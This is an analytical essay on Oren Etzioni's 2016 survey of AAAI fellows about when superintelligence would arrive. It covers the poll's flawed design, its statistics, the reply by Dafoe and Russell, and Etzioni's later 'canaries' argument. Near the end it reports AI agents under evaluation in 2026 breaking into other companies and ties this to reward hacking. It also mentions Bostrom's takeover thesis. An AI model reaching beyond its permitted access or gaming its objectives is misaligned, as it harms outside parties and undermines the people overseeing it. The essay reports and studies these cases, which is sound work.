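# The 2016 survey of AAAI fellows on when superintelligence will arrive, and how it stands today

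## What did the 2016 survey ask AAAI fellows, and what did they answer?

In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni put a single question to fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society for AI research. He asked when "we" would achieve superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Eighty fellows replied. None expected it within 10 years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 said it would never come. Etzioni published the figures that September in MIT Technology Review and took them as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The poll was small and quick, but later surveys of AI researchers list it among their predecessors.

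### AAAI and its fellows

AAAI began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2007, though Etzioni's article still used the old one. In 1990 it started a fellows programme to honour people who had made significant contributions to the field, usually over ten years or more. Members nominate candidates each February, and a committee of nine fellows, led by the society's immediate past president, usually picks five to ten. Besides research, the committee gives some weight to leadership in AAAI and similar bodies.

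The fellows in 2016 were therefore senior figures, and many were very senior, because the early intakes were much larger than the later ones. AAAI lists roughly 275 people who had become fellows by 2016, and about half of them joined between 1990 and 1994. Many were known for their work in planning, logic, expert systems or computer vision. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was in the first group, in 1990. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning, became fellows only in 2020, so Etzioni's poll could not have included them.

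### Why Etzioni ran the poll

Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Its founder, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, had chosen him to run it in September 2013. Etzioni took leave from the University of Washington, where he had taught since 1991 and had worked on web search and on software that extracts information from text. He had been an AAAI fellow himself since 2003.

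In 2008–09 he sat on an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, whose brief included the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. In December 2014 he published an essay titled *AI Won't Exterminate Us — It Will Empower Us*.

By then the fear had reached a wide audience. In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in which he argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans would be very hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The book sold well. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that same year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates also said he was concerned, as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* recounts.

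In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni complained of alarming headlines in the Guardian and Newsweek and blamed many of them on Bostrom's influence. He also criticized the data in Bostrom's book, which pooled four surveys to estimate a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Etzioni pointed out that those surveyed included participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and did not account for how much of the data came from Greece. Etzioni thought this was a weak basis for a book of more than 300 pages about a catastrophic risk.

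Etzioni's criticism was somewhat selective, because he did not mention that another of the four groups came from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought up that group in their reply that autumn, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Still, Etzioni's remedy was sensible on its face. If the quality of the respondents was in doubt, he could ask people whose standing in the field nobody would question.

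### Superintelligence, HLMI and AGI

Forecasters use several terms for the advanced AI they predict, and treating those terms as synonyms causes much confusion in this debate.

Etzioni's question defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. A machine that only equalled a good mathematician and a competent lawyer would not qualify, because the comparison is with the best people in each field. Nor would a machine that outclassed every living mathematician but handled people badly. Etzioni credited this wording to Bostrom's book, but the book's second chapter instead describes an intellect far better than humans at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Bostrom repeat that definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It compares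 the machine with humans in general, but still requires a large margin across nearly all domains, so the two versions probably would not have drawn very different answers.

The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that could do a nurse's job, but at ten times a nurse's wage, would not meet this definition. The machine does have to do the work better than people, but any margin is enough. Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 had used the same term for something weaker, a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, so HLMI forecasts from the two surveys are not directly comparable.

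Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but the term has no settled definition. Forecasters disagree about whether AGI requires physical skills and whether it should be compared with an average adult or an expert. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on how quickly machines improve after reaching roughly the human level. Müller and Bostrom describe one possibility, the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine about as capable as its makers designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on. Superintelligence might follow AGI almost at once if this process ran quickly, but decades could pass if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or had to wait for slow experiments and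 new hardware.

The respondents to the 2012–13 survey allowed for a long gap between HLMI and superintelligence. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050, and they expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. A fellow who in March 2016 expected HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2060 would have agreed with Bostrom's timetable and also answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni had changed both the group of experts and the event they were asked to date.

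### One question, four answers

AAAI sent the anonymous survey to 193 fellows on Etzioni's behalf in early March 2016. That was a large part of the fellowship, though not all of it. Etzioni did not explain the number, but AAAI keeps a separate list of fellows who are current members and may have used such a list for the mailing.

The survey named Bostrom and his book, quoted the definition of superintelligence, and then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Within about a week, 80 of the 193 fellows surveyed had replied, a response rate of 41%.

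| Answer | Share of replies | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published only percentages, but the number of fellows behind each answer can be calculated, since each of the 80 respondents accounts for 1.25 percentage points. Counted from March 2016, the ten-year period ended in March 2026 and the 25-year period ends in March 2041. The largest group of fellows therefore expected superintelligence after early 2041, with no upper limit on the date.

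It is not entirely clear how the fellows entered their answers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a short record of the poll, concludes that they seem to have picked one of four categories, but allows that they may have typed in a number of years, which Etzioni then grouped. The evidence for categories is that Russell, who took part, later said he had answered "more than 25 years". That is the wording of the option, and someone asked for a number would be unlikely to write it.

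Although the survey was anonymous, 44 of the 80 respondents chose to give their names. Etzioni listed four of them: Hinton, the Stanford Turing Award winner Edward Feigenbaum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Peter Norvig of Google. He did not report how any of the four answered, so the poll cannot be cited for their individual views.

### "Beyond the foreseeable horizon"

The fellows answered in March 2016, and the results appeared six months later. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, wrongly dated the poll to that summer. MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article on 20 September 2016 under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. According to the subtitle, among the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". Etzioni had asked the fellows for a date but not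 about threats, and Dafoe and Russell made this a main point of their reply.

To get his article's central figure, Etzioni added the 67.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" to the 25% who had answered "never". He concluded that for 92.5% of the respondents, or 74 people, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That phrase was his own, and nothing in the question identified 25 years as the limit of what anyone can foresee. His total combines people who thought superintelligence would never be achieved with people who expected it in their grandchildren's lifetime or perhaps their own. One could equally well add the 67.5% to the remaining 7.5% and conclude that 75% of the fellows, or 60 people, expected superintelligence to arrive at some time. Dafoe and Russell suggested that this would have made just as good a headline.

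Etzioni supported his reading with comments from fellows. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another argued that AI was competing with millions of years of brain evolution, and that although single-purpose software could rival people and sometimes beat them, "the world is not neatly compartmentalized into single-problem questions". A third called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and likened him to Donald Trump. In a note of 2 November 2016, which the magazine appended to the reply by Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for quoting the comment about Bostrom and reported that Bostrom had accepted an apology by e-mail.

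The comment about single-problem questions was close to Etzioni's own view of the technology. He wrote that he would have liked to extrapolate from the current state of AI instead of polling people, but that no one had a quantitative measure of how near machines were to human-level intelligence. Programs already played chess and Go better than any human, but none had scored above 60% on an eighth-grade science test, or above 48% on a test of working out what simple ambiguous sentences mean. The science test was part of New York's Regents exam. Etzioni's institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass it, and he told Carmichael that the 60% covered only the multiple-choice part. He thought superhuman play at Go did not carry over to a broad range of tasks. That was a fair description of the systems that existed in 2016, but not a guide to how long it would stay true.

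The body of the article is more cautious than its headline. Etzioni granted that surveys have limited scientific value, because the phrasing of the question and the choice of respondents can sway the results, but he defended using one because Bostrom had relied on surveys too. He disputed the urgency of the potential risk from superintelligence, but counted it among the valid concerns about AI, along with lost jobs and autonomous weapons. He concluded only that the available data did not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon, and added that gloomy forecasts often leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. In the interview with Carmichael, he went further and called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years.

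Other accounts left out most of this caution. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, a news item from the same week, answered its title with "Not much" and described the fellows as ordinary members of the association. AI Ethics' *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) cited the article to support the claim that most mainstream AI researchers thought the doomsday concerns unfounded.

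MIT Technology Review later changed the headline. By November 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the page, it was *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, though the web address still contained the original words. *Bostrom S.A.I.?* (2016), a blog post signed RedQ, cites the article under a title that asks whether the experts were worried, so there may have been another version in between. The 2019 headline is milder than the first, but it still attributes an opinion about danger to the experts, based on a poll that asked them when superintelligence would arrive.

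## How much can one question with four answers show?

Each fellow answered Etzioni's question by naming one period, but a careful forecaster would spread probability over many years, because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. The forecaster might give it a 5% chance of arriving in the next ten years, another 15% in the fifteen years after that, and so on, with some probability left for it never arriving.

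Forecasters usually draw such a view as a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve never falls, and it levels off below 100% for anyone who thinks the event may not happen. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) estimated such a curve for each machine-learning researcher who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. They asked each person for three points on the curve, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Then they fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The four answer boxes in Etzioni's survey don't provide the points needed to fit a curve this way.

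### What a tick leaves out

Suppose that two fellows held the following views in March 2016.

| Arrival of superintelligence | Fellow A | Fellow B |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| In 10–25 years | 30% | 1% |
| In more than 25 years | 55% | 89% |
| Never | 5% | 10% |

Both would correctly tick "more than 25 years", because each thinks that period is the most likely, and their votes would look identical in Etzioni's results. Yet Fellow A puts the chance of superintelligence by March 2041 at 40%, and Fellow B puts it at 1%. A government that believed A would probably start preparing at once, while one that believed B might reasonably wait.

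Fellow A's views are plausible. AI Impacts reports that the median answers in the 2016 researcher survey were a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years, a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100 years. Someone who held those views about superintelligence would tick "more than 25 years" and still give it roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving sooner, if we draw a straight line between the 10% and 50% points.

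Etzioni also did not tell the fellows which answer to choose if they gave some probability to several. A fellow might have given 15% to the next 10 years, 32% to the period from 10 to 25 years, 28% to later dates and 25% to never. The most likely answer would then be "10–25 years", but the chance of superintelligence within 25 years would be only 47%, so the date with even odds would fall in "more than 25 years". A cautious fellow might instead have named the period by which superintelligence was nearly certain. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tried treating the answers as dates for a 90% chance and found them similar to Müller and Bostrom's. He still thought the question too ambiguous, and the answers too coarse, to support many conclusions. Dafoe and Russell were right on this point when they called the survey instrument inferior to Bostrom's.

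Etzioni's percentages are compatible with very different average estimates of the chance that superintelligence will arrive within 25 years. Suppose every fellow ticked the period containing the date by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving. Then 74 of them put the chance of arrival within 25 years below 50%, and six put it at 50% or more. If the 74 all thought the chance was close to zero and the six thought it was exactly 50%, the average across the 80 fellows was about 4%. If the 74 were all just short of 50% and the six were certain, the average was almost 54%.

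The poll does not give a median year either. If the 80 answers are sorted from earliest to latest, with "never" last, the 40th and 41st are both among the 54 that chose "more than 25 years". The median fellow therefore expected superintelligence after March 2041, but a median of 2045 would fit the answers as well as one of 2400. Leaving out the 20 fellows who said "never" does not help, because the median answer of the remaining 60 is also "more than 25 years".

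### The two boxes without an end date

A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have chosen the same answer, "more than 25 years", as the one who wrote "Centuries most likely". Carmichael reported that many fellows would have said "several centuries from now" if Etzioni had offered that option, but did not say how many.

An older poll suggests how much one more answer option can reveal. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked participants for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 123 votes, 14 were for 26 to 50 years, 50 for more than 50 years and 50 for never. Etzioni's options would have combined the 14 and the first 50 into one group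 of 64, and readers could not have known that most of that group expected a date after 2056.

The 20 fellows who chose "never" may have meant different things by it. Some may have believed that no machine could ever have general wisdom. Others may have thought superintelligence possible but expected people to ban it, or to lose interest once cheaper, narrower systems met their needs. Still others may have thought it would probably never happen, without ruling it out.

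Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" separately for each level of probability. Of their 170 respondents, only two (1%) said the chance of HLMI would never reach 10%, and seven (4%) said it would never reach 50%, but 28 (16%) said it would never reach 90%. The share of experts who say "never" therefore depends heavily on the level of probability in the question. Etzioni's 25% comes from a question about superintelligence, a more demanding target than HLMI, and that question stated no level of confidence.

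People are not very consistent about "never" either. In the same survey, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, agreed that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet most of them apparently went on to name a year by which it would have a 50% chance of existing. At AI@50, 41% of those who voted thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 14% thought people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The word "every" may explain part of that gap. Bostrom's definition, as Etzioni quoted it, also requires superiority in "practically every field".

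Etzioni's question also set no conditions. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without such an instruction, the answers could reflect expectations about world events as well as AI. A fellow who thought superintelligence was technically 20 years away could reasonably have chosen a later answer because they feared a world war or a collapse in research funding. Etzioni also asked when "we will achieve" superintelligence, which could mean building a single machine in a laboratory or having one that people use. Respondents to the 2016 researcher survey were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Experiments in other surveys found that changes in wording could move forecasts by decades.

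### Eighty replies and 113 silences

Even a perfect question would leave some sampling error with 80 replies. Six of the 80 fellows, or 7.5%, expected superintelligence within 25 years. If the 80 were a random draw from a large body of similar experts, the 95% interval around that share would run from about 3.5% to 15%, using Wilson's method, a standard one for small counts. The true share could thus be half or twice what Etzioni reported. For the 193 fellows on the mailing list alone, the interval narrows to roughly 4% to 14%, because the replies cover a large part of the list.

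No fellow chose "in the next 10 years", but some experts could still have held that view. If a share *p* of all experts held it, the chance of finding none of them in 80 random draws would be (1 − *p*)^80. That chance is 5% when *p* is 3.7%, and 2.5% when *p* is 4.5%, so the upper limit on the share is about 4% to 5%, depending on how strict the test is.

These intervals account only for chance in who replied. They are valid only if a fellow's opinion had nothing to do with the decision to reply, and 113 of the 193 fellows did not reply. Without that assumption, the share of fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years could be anywhere from 3% (six of 193), if all 113 would have said "more than 25 years" or "never", to 62% (119 of 193), if all 113 would have chosen an earlier date. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to each answer.

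| Answer | Share of the 80 replies | 95% interval | Possible share of all 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0–5% | 0–59% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 3.5–15% | 3–62% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 57–77% | 28–87% |
| Never | 25% | 17–35% | 10–69% |

The extremes are very unlikely. They require all 113 fellows who did not reply to have agreed on one answer, while the 80 who replied split among three answers. Most people who ignore an e-mail survey do so for reasons unrelated to its question, such as travel or a full inbox. Even a bare majority for arrival within 25 years would have needed 91 of the 113, or about 80%, compared with 7.5% of those who replied. If the fellows who did not reply had been three times as likely as those who did to expect superintelligence by 2041, the overall share would still have been only about 16%.

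Some smaller bias is possible, though. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of those invited from two conferences on AGI replied, compared with 29% of the hundred most-cited authors in AI and 10% of the Greek association, perhaps partly because the AGI group knew the organisers. The AGI group also gave the earliest dates. Etzioni's question began with Bostrom's name, and the fellow who called Bostrom a scare monger clearly had a motive to answer. A fellow who thought the subject silly may have deleted the message. It is hard to say which way all this would have pushed the result.

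To find out whether the fellows who didn't reply held different views, Etzioni could have picked about 30 of them at random and pursued them until they answered. An easier check is to compare respondents with non-respondents on public facts such as seniority, citations and country, as Grace and colleagues did in 2016. That isn't possible for the 36 anonymous replies to Etzioni's poll, but anyone who still has the names of the other 44 respondents could compare them with the full mailing list by field and year of election.

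### Whom do the fellows represent?

There were good reasons to ask AAAI fellows. AAAI publishes their names, so the organiser can count those who did not answer, and their peers had chosen them for their research, not for an interest in superintelligence. Walsh worried about the mix of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey, because only 29 of the 170 came from the list of most-cited authors, while 72 had attended the AGI conferences and might have been inclined to expect early success. Many fellows had also worked through at least one "AI winter", when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much, so they had good reason to distrust optimistic dates.

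AAAI fellowships reward past work, and many of the fellows had trained and made their names long before deep learning became the leading method in AI, so in 2016 they were not necessarily the people who best understood how fast neural networks were improving. Eminent scientists can also forecast badly. Dafoe and Russell recalled that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That is only one anecdote, but Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study in which political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they argue that technical progress is often more regular than politics, and that averaging many forecasts removes some of the error.

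Surveys so far suggest that senior researchers don't give later dates than junior ones. In the 2016 researcher survey, neither citations nor years since starting a PhD predicted when a person expected HLMI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also found no significant effect of citations or time in the field in their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. However, the median respondent in 2016 had a career of only six years, and the 2023 comparison rests on groups of 36 to 65 people, so the surveys could have missed a moderate difference. Both results are weak evidence about the views of someone whom AAAI honoured in 1990.

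The nearest match to the fellows is Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited authors, whom they describe as senior and older than the average academic. This group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, the same as the Greek association's and ten years later than the AGI group's. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI, compared with 55% in the Greek association and 90% in the AGI group. The Greek researchers were not especially senior, so the groups seem to divide more by enthusiasm for AGI than by age.

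A researcher's subfield seems to matter even less. Walsh found that the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, in the weaker 2012–13 sense, was 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists. In the 2023 survey, forecasts by authors from the two main machine-learning conferences differed by only about three months from those by authors at four other venues, including AAAI's own conference. There is therefore little support for the complaint that Etzioni asked the wrong kind of AI researcher.

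Where people studied made a much larger difference. In the 2016 researcher survey, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years among those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America. Most AAAI fellows probably studied in North America, which may have pushed their answers later, though nobody appears to have checked.

Better-chosen experts might also have disagreed with one another. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Etzioni would probably have learned more by asking the same fellows for probabilities than by looking for better experts.

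## Does a date more than 25 years away mean that there is no threat?

Even if the fellows had given Etzioni exact probabilities for every year of the century, he would have needed a further argument to reach his headline, because an arrival date for superintelligence is not a judgement about its dangers. He never set that argument out in full, but it seems to run like this:

1. Most AI experts expect superintelligence in more than 25 years, or never.
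2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. Experts do not see a threat in something beyond the foreseeable horizon.
4. Therefore, most AI experts do not see superintelligence as a threat.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Etzioni used his survey to support the claim about dates, but he asserted the claim about the horizon without defending it. He did not state the step from horizon to threat, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

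"Beyond the foreseeable horizon" could mean that nobody can predict the arrival of a technology more than 25 years ahead. That is plausible, but it also undermines the fellows who answered "never", since they were making a prediction about that period. Or it could mean that nobody can say anything useful about the world that far ahead. Governments plan pensions and nuclear waste storage over much longer periods, and Etzioni did not keep to such a limit himself. His Ai2 page, *Oren Etzioni*, lists among his press appearances an October 2015 Telegraph feature in which six experts predicted life in 2045.

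Etzioni's 25-year horizon also moves forward each year. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have put it 29 years away in 2016, but only 25 years away in 2020. By Etzioni's reasoning, that fellow could start to see a threat in 2020 without having learned anything new about AI.

The unstated step is the weakest. Russell answered "more than 25 years" and was worried, so we can't tell from that answer whether a person sees a threat. Perhaps most of the other 73 fellows who answered "more than 25 years" or "never" were not worried, but Etzioni did not ask, so he had no way of knowing.

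The step also fails in the other direction, because a fellow could have expected superintelligence within 15 years and thought it harmless. Etzioni's main reason for calm had little to do with dates. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his essay of that December, in which he complained that the dystopian view of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that saying AI will start doing what it wants is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations. If he was right, a superintelligent machine would be safe even if it arrived next year, but a delay until 2060 would not make it safe if he was wrong.

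Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed the calculator argument within days. In the comments under SeekingEternity (2014), in *[link] Etzioni*, one reader argued that a general problem-solving tool needs only a simple loop around it to become an agent, a system that keeps acting on the world by itself. Another pointed out that a machine could do harm with the goals people gave it, without inventing ultimate goals of its own. Etzioni made much the same point in 2026.

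### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review in early November 2016. They objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats, and accused him of answering an argument that Bostrom had never made. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was near. He thought the experts in his surveys had put too little probability on late dates. He could therefore have answered "more than 25 years" himself, and Etzioni's reasoning would have counted him among the experts who saw no threat from superintelligence.

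They added that Bostrom's data showed what experts thought about the danger, since he had asked them. By their account, more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. "Badly" covers much more than extinction, but the question did address whether experts saw a threat.

Dafoe and Russell also compared superintelligence with climate change. They argued that if we should ignore a catastrophe because most experts place it more than 25 years away, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of a warming planet and scold the people who mention them. An important difference is that by 2016 scientists had measured the warming and understood its cause, while the danger from superintelligence rested on reasoning about machines that nobody had built. The comparison still shows that distance in time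 is not enough to dismiss a risk, which was all they needed to answer Etzioni, but it can't show that the AI risk is real.

Their alternative headline slightly overstated the result by calling superintelligence "inevitable", because a fellow who picked a period had only said when it would come, not that nothing could prevent it.

Etzioni's published response was short and friendly. Besides apologizing for the Trump comparison, he said he thought the three of them agreed that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data, which he called the key point of his article, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He conceded that they differed on many details and ended with "time will tell". He did not answer the objection that his data concerned dates, or defend his inference from dates to threats.

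He had described the poll differently a few weeks earlier. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an October 2016 interview in Scientific American, he said he had asked the fellows when a computer system would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense". That is human-level AI, a lower bar than the superintelligence in his question. This description made the fellows look more sceptical than they were, because someone could expect human-level AI well before 2041 and still answer "more than 25 years" about superintelligence.

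Asked in the interview about the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates, Etzioni agreed that AI could "absolutely" spell doom over a thousand years or an indefinite future. He put the existential risks "decades away if not centuries away" and did not want them to distract people from concerns about jobs, weapons and discrimination by software that decides on loans. He accepted that the threat was possible but thought it was too distant to deserve much attention yet, which is a more defensible position than his headline.

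### When would the work have to start?

Whether a distant threat deserves attention now depends on how long it takes to prepare for it. If superintelligence will arrive in year *T* and making it safe takes *L* years, the work has to begin by *T* − *L*. For example, if it arrives in 2056 and preparation takes 30 years, the work must start by 2026. People who waited until the date came within Etzioni's 25-year horizon would start in 2031, five years too late. His horizon is a safe guide only if preparation takes less than 25 years. Since nobody knows *T*, a cautious planner also has to allow for the earlier plausible dates.

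In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell compared the threat to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. He was answering the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there, because companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

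*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) is a second counterexample to the idea that a late date implies a lack of concern. It argues that HLMI would come later than AI scientists tended to predict, but that research should begin anyway because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination.

Etzioni's side has a reasonable reply to the asteroid comparison. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is and what it would take to deflect one, but in 2016 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work. Safety research on an unknown design could easily be wasted, and the researchers could have spent that time on harms that software was already causing. This disagreement is about how much early work to do and what kind, which a survey of dates can't settle.

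There is now some evidence that early work can identify real problems in systems that do not yet exist. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published by Dario Amodei and five co-authors in 2016, the year of the poll, discussed "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score in a way that its designers did not intend. Ten years later Etzioni, writing in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, named reward hacking as the failure behind a series of break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. The paper did not solve the problem, and Etzioni thinks the remedy, better alignment of the AI with what people want, will never be reliable enough. The lack of a solution after a decade supports the case for starting early.

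### The canaries

In 2020 Etzioni made a better argument for waiting, in another MIT Technology Review article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He asked what would alert people that superintelligence was "around the corner", rather than asking experts for a date. He called such signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A canary "collapses" when AI gains a fundamental new capability.

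He named four and called the list illustrative. He excluded success at games such as Go because he thought people still did most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, because a machine that passed would already have reached human level and the warning would come too late.

| Canary | What Etzioni required in 2020 | Where it stands in late 2026 |
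|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | A program that works out for itself what to learn and how, including which data to collect and label | Largely here: AI agents design and run machine-learning experiments, though people usually choose the overall goal |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level, including in unusual situations | Partly here: driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but within set areas |
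| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, considering complications and consulting other doctors across a wide range of cases | Partly here: chatbots take medical histories and suggest diagnoses, but human doctors remain responsible for treatment |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic, and common-sense reading of ambiguous sentences | Here: ordinary chatbots do both |

Etzioni illustrated the last of these with the voice assistant Alexa. He told Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because "it" was too large and asked what he should do, but Alexa could not answer. He wrote that when AI can't work out what "it" means, it is hard to believe AI is about to take over the world.

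The argument improves on the poll because it depends on events that anyone can check instead of guesses about the future, and because it states the assumption about time that Etzioni left out in 2016. He wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and decide on red lines that AI must not cross. *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers some support for this. A society that already used driverless cars and AI doctors would have had to solve smaller versions of the safety problem, although those solutions might not work for more powerful systems.

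That October, Etzioni told the philosopher John Etchemendy that the canaries "haven't yet fallen" (Stanford HAI, *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, 2020). He was most interested in the canary about formulating learning problems. People defined the problem and prepared the data, he said, and the machine did only the "last mile". He compared machine learning to baby penguins whose parents catch, chew and regurgitate their fish. If the canaries did not fall, he said, the danger was still hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries" away. He also proposed starting any serious Turing test with the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays, and current models do well on it.

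At least one of Etzioni's canaries has therefore collapsed, and arguably two. The first was conversation, with the chatbots of late 2022 and 2023. By the standard Etzioni set in 2020, when he described all the canaries as healthy, the warning came in less than three years.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a LessWrong post that reprints his article with objections, argues that a canary, or early warning sign, can't both show that human-level AI is close and leave "ample time" to prepare. Waiting for the first clear sign is safe only if the time between it and human-level AI is longer than the time people need to agree that the sign is real plus the time they need to prepare. Etzioni did not estimate any of these three lengths of time.

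The delay *D* is easy to overlook. People can argue for years about whether a self-driving taxi in Phoenix counts as human-level driving. Progress on a canary can also go unnoticed. A commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score on sentences like the one about the trophy from 63% to 71%. Etzioni's article did not mention this result. People score about 92%.

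The post's author, writing as COVID-19 began to spread, compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak had started. Etzioni had also accused Bostrom and others of relying on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what one does. The author rejected this comparison because people who buy insurance or wear seatbelts are not making Pascal's wager, and because the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was not tiny. Etzioni's own poll supports the second point, since even the low estimate of the fellows' average view was about a 4% chance of superintelligence by 2041. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear reactors worry about much smaller probabilities.

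Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) later tried to make the idea more systematic. *Artificial Canaries* proposed a method for identifying early signs of transformative progress in AI, so that governments and the public could act in advance. These signs are much more useful for that purpose as triggers for an existing plan than as a reason to delay planning.

The events of summer 2026 suggest that having more time does not mean developers will use it to prepare. Etzioni recounted in GeekWire that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed between 21 July and 6 August that AI systems under evaluation had broken into other companies. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but the connection was open, even though cutting it off is one of the simplest safety measures. The disclosures came more than three years after chatbots had passed Etzioni's conversation test, and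 nine years after he had called in the New York Times for every AI to have an "impregnable 'off switch'".

### Etzioni and Russell ten years later

The poll dropped out of the argument quite early. Etzioni did not mention it in his 2020 article, nor did Russell in his 2019 one, though Russell criticised Etzioni for accusing Musk and Hawking of Luddism and for claiming that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. Press reports in 2016 and 2017 had treated the poll as a verdict on danger. It was only a forecast of dates, and AI Impacts and the later surveys of researchers treat it as one more such forecast.

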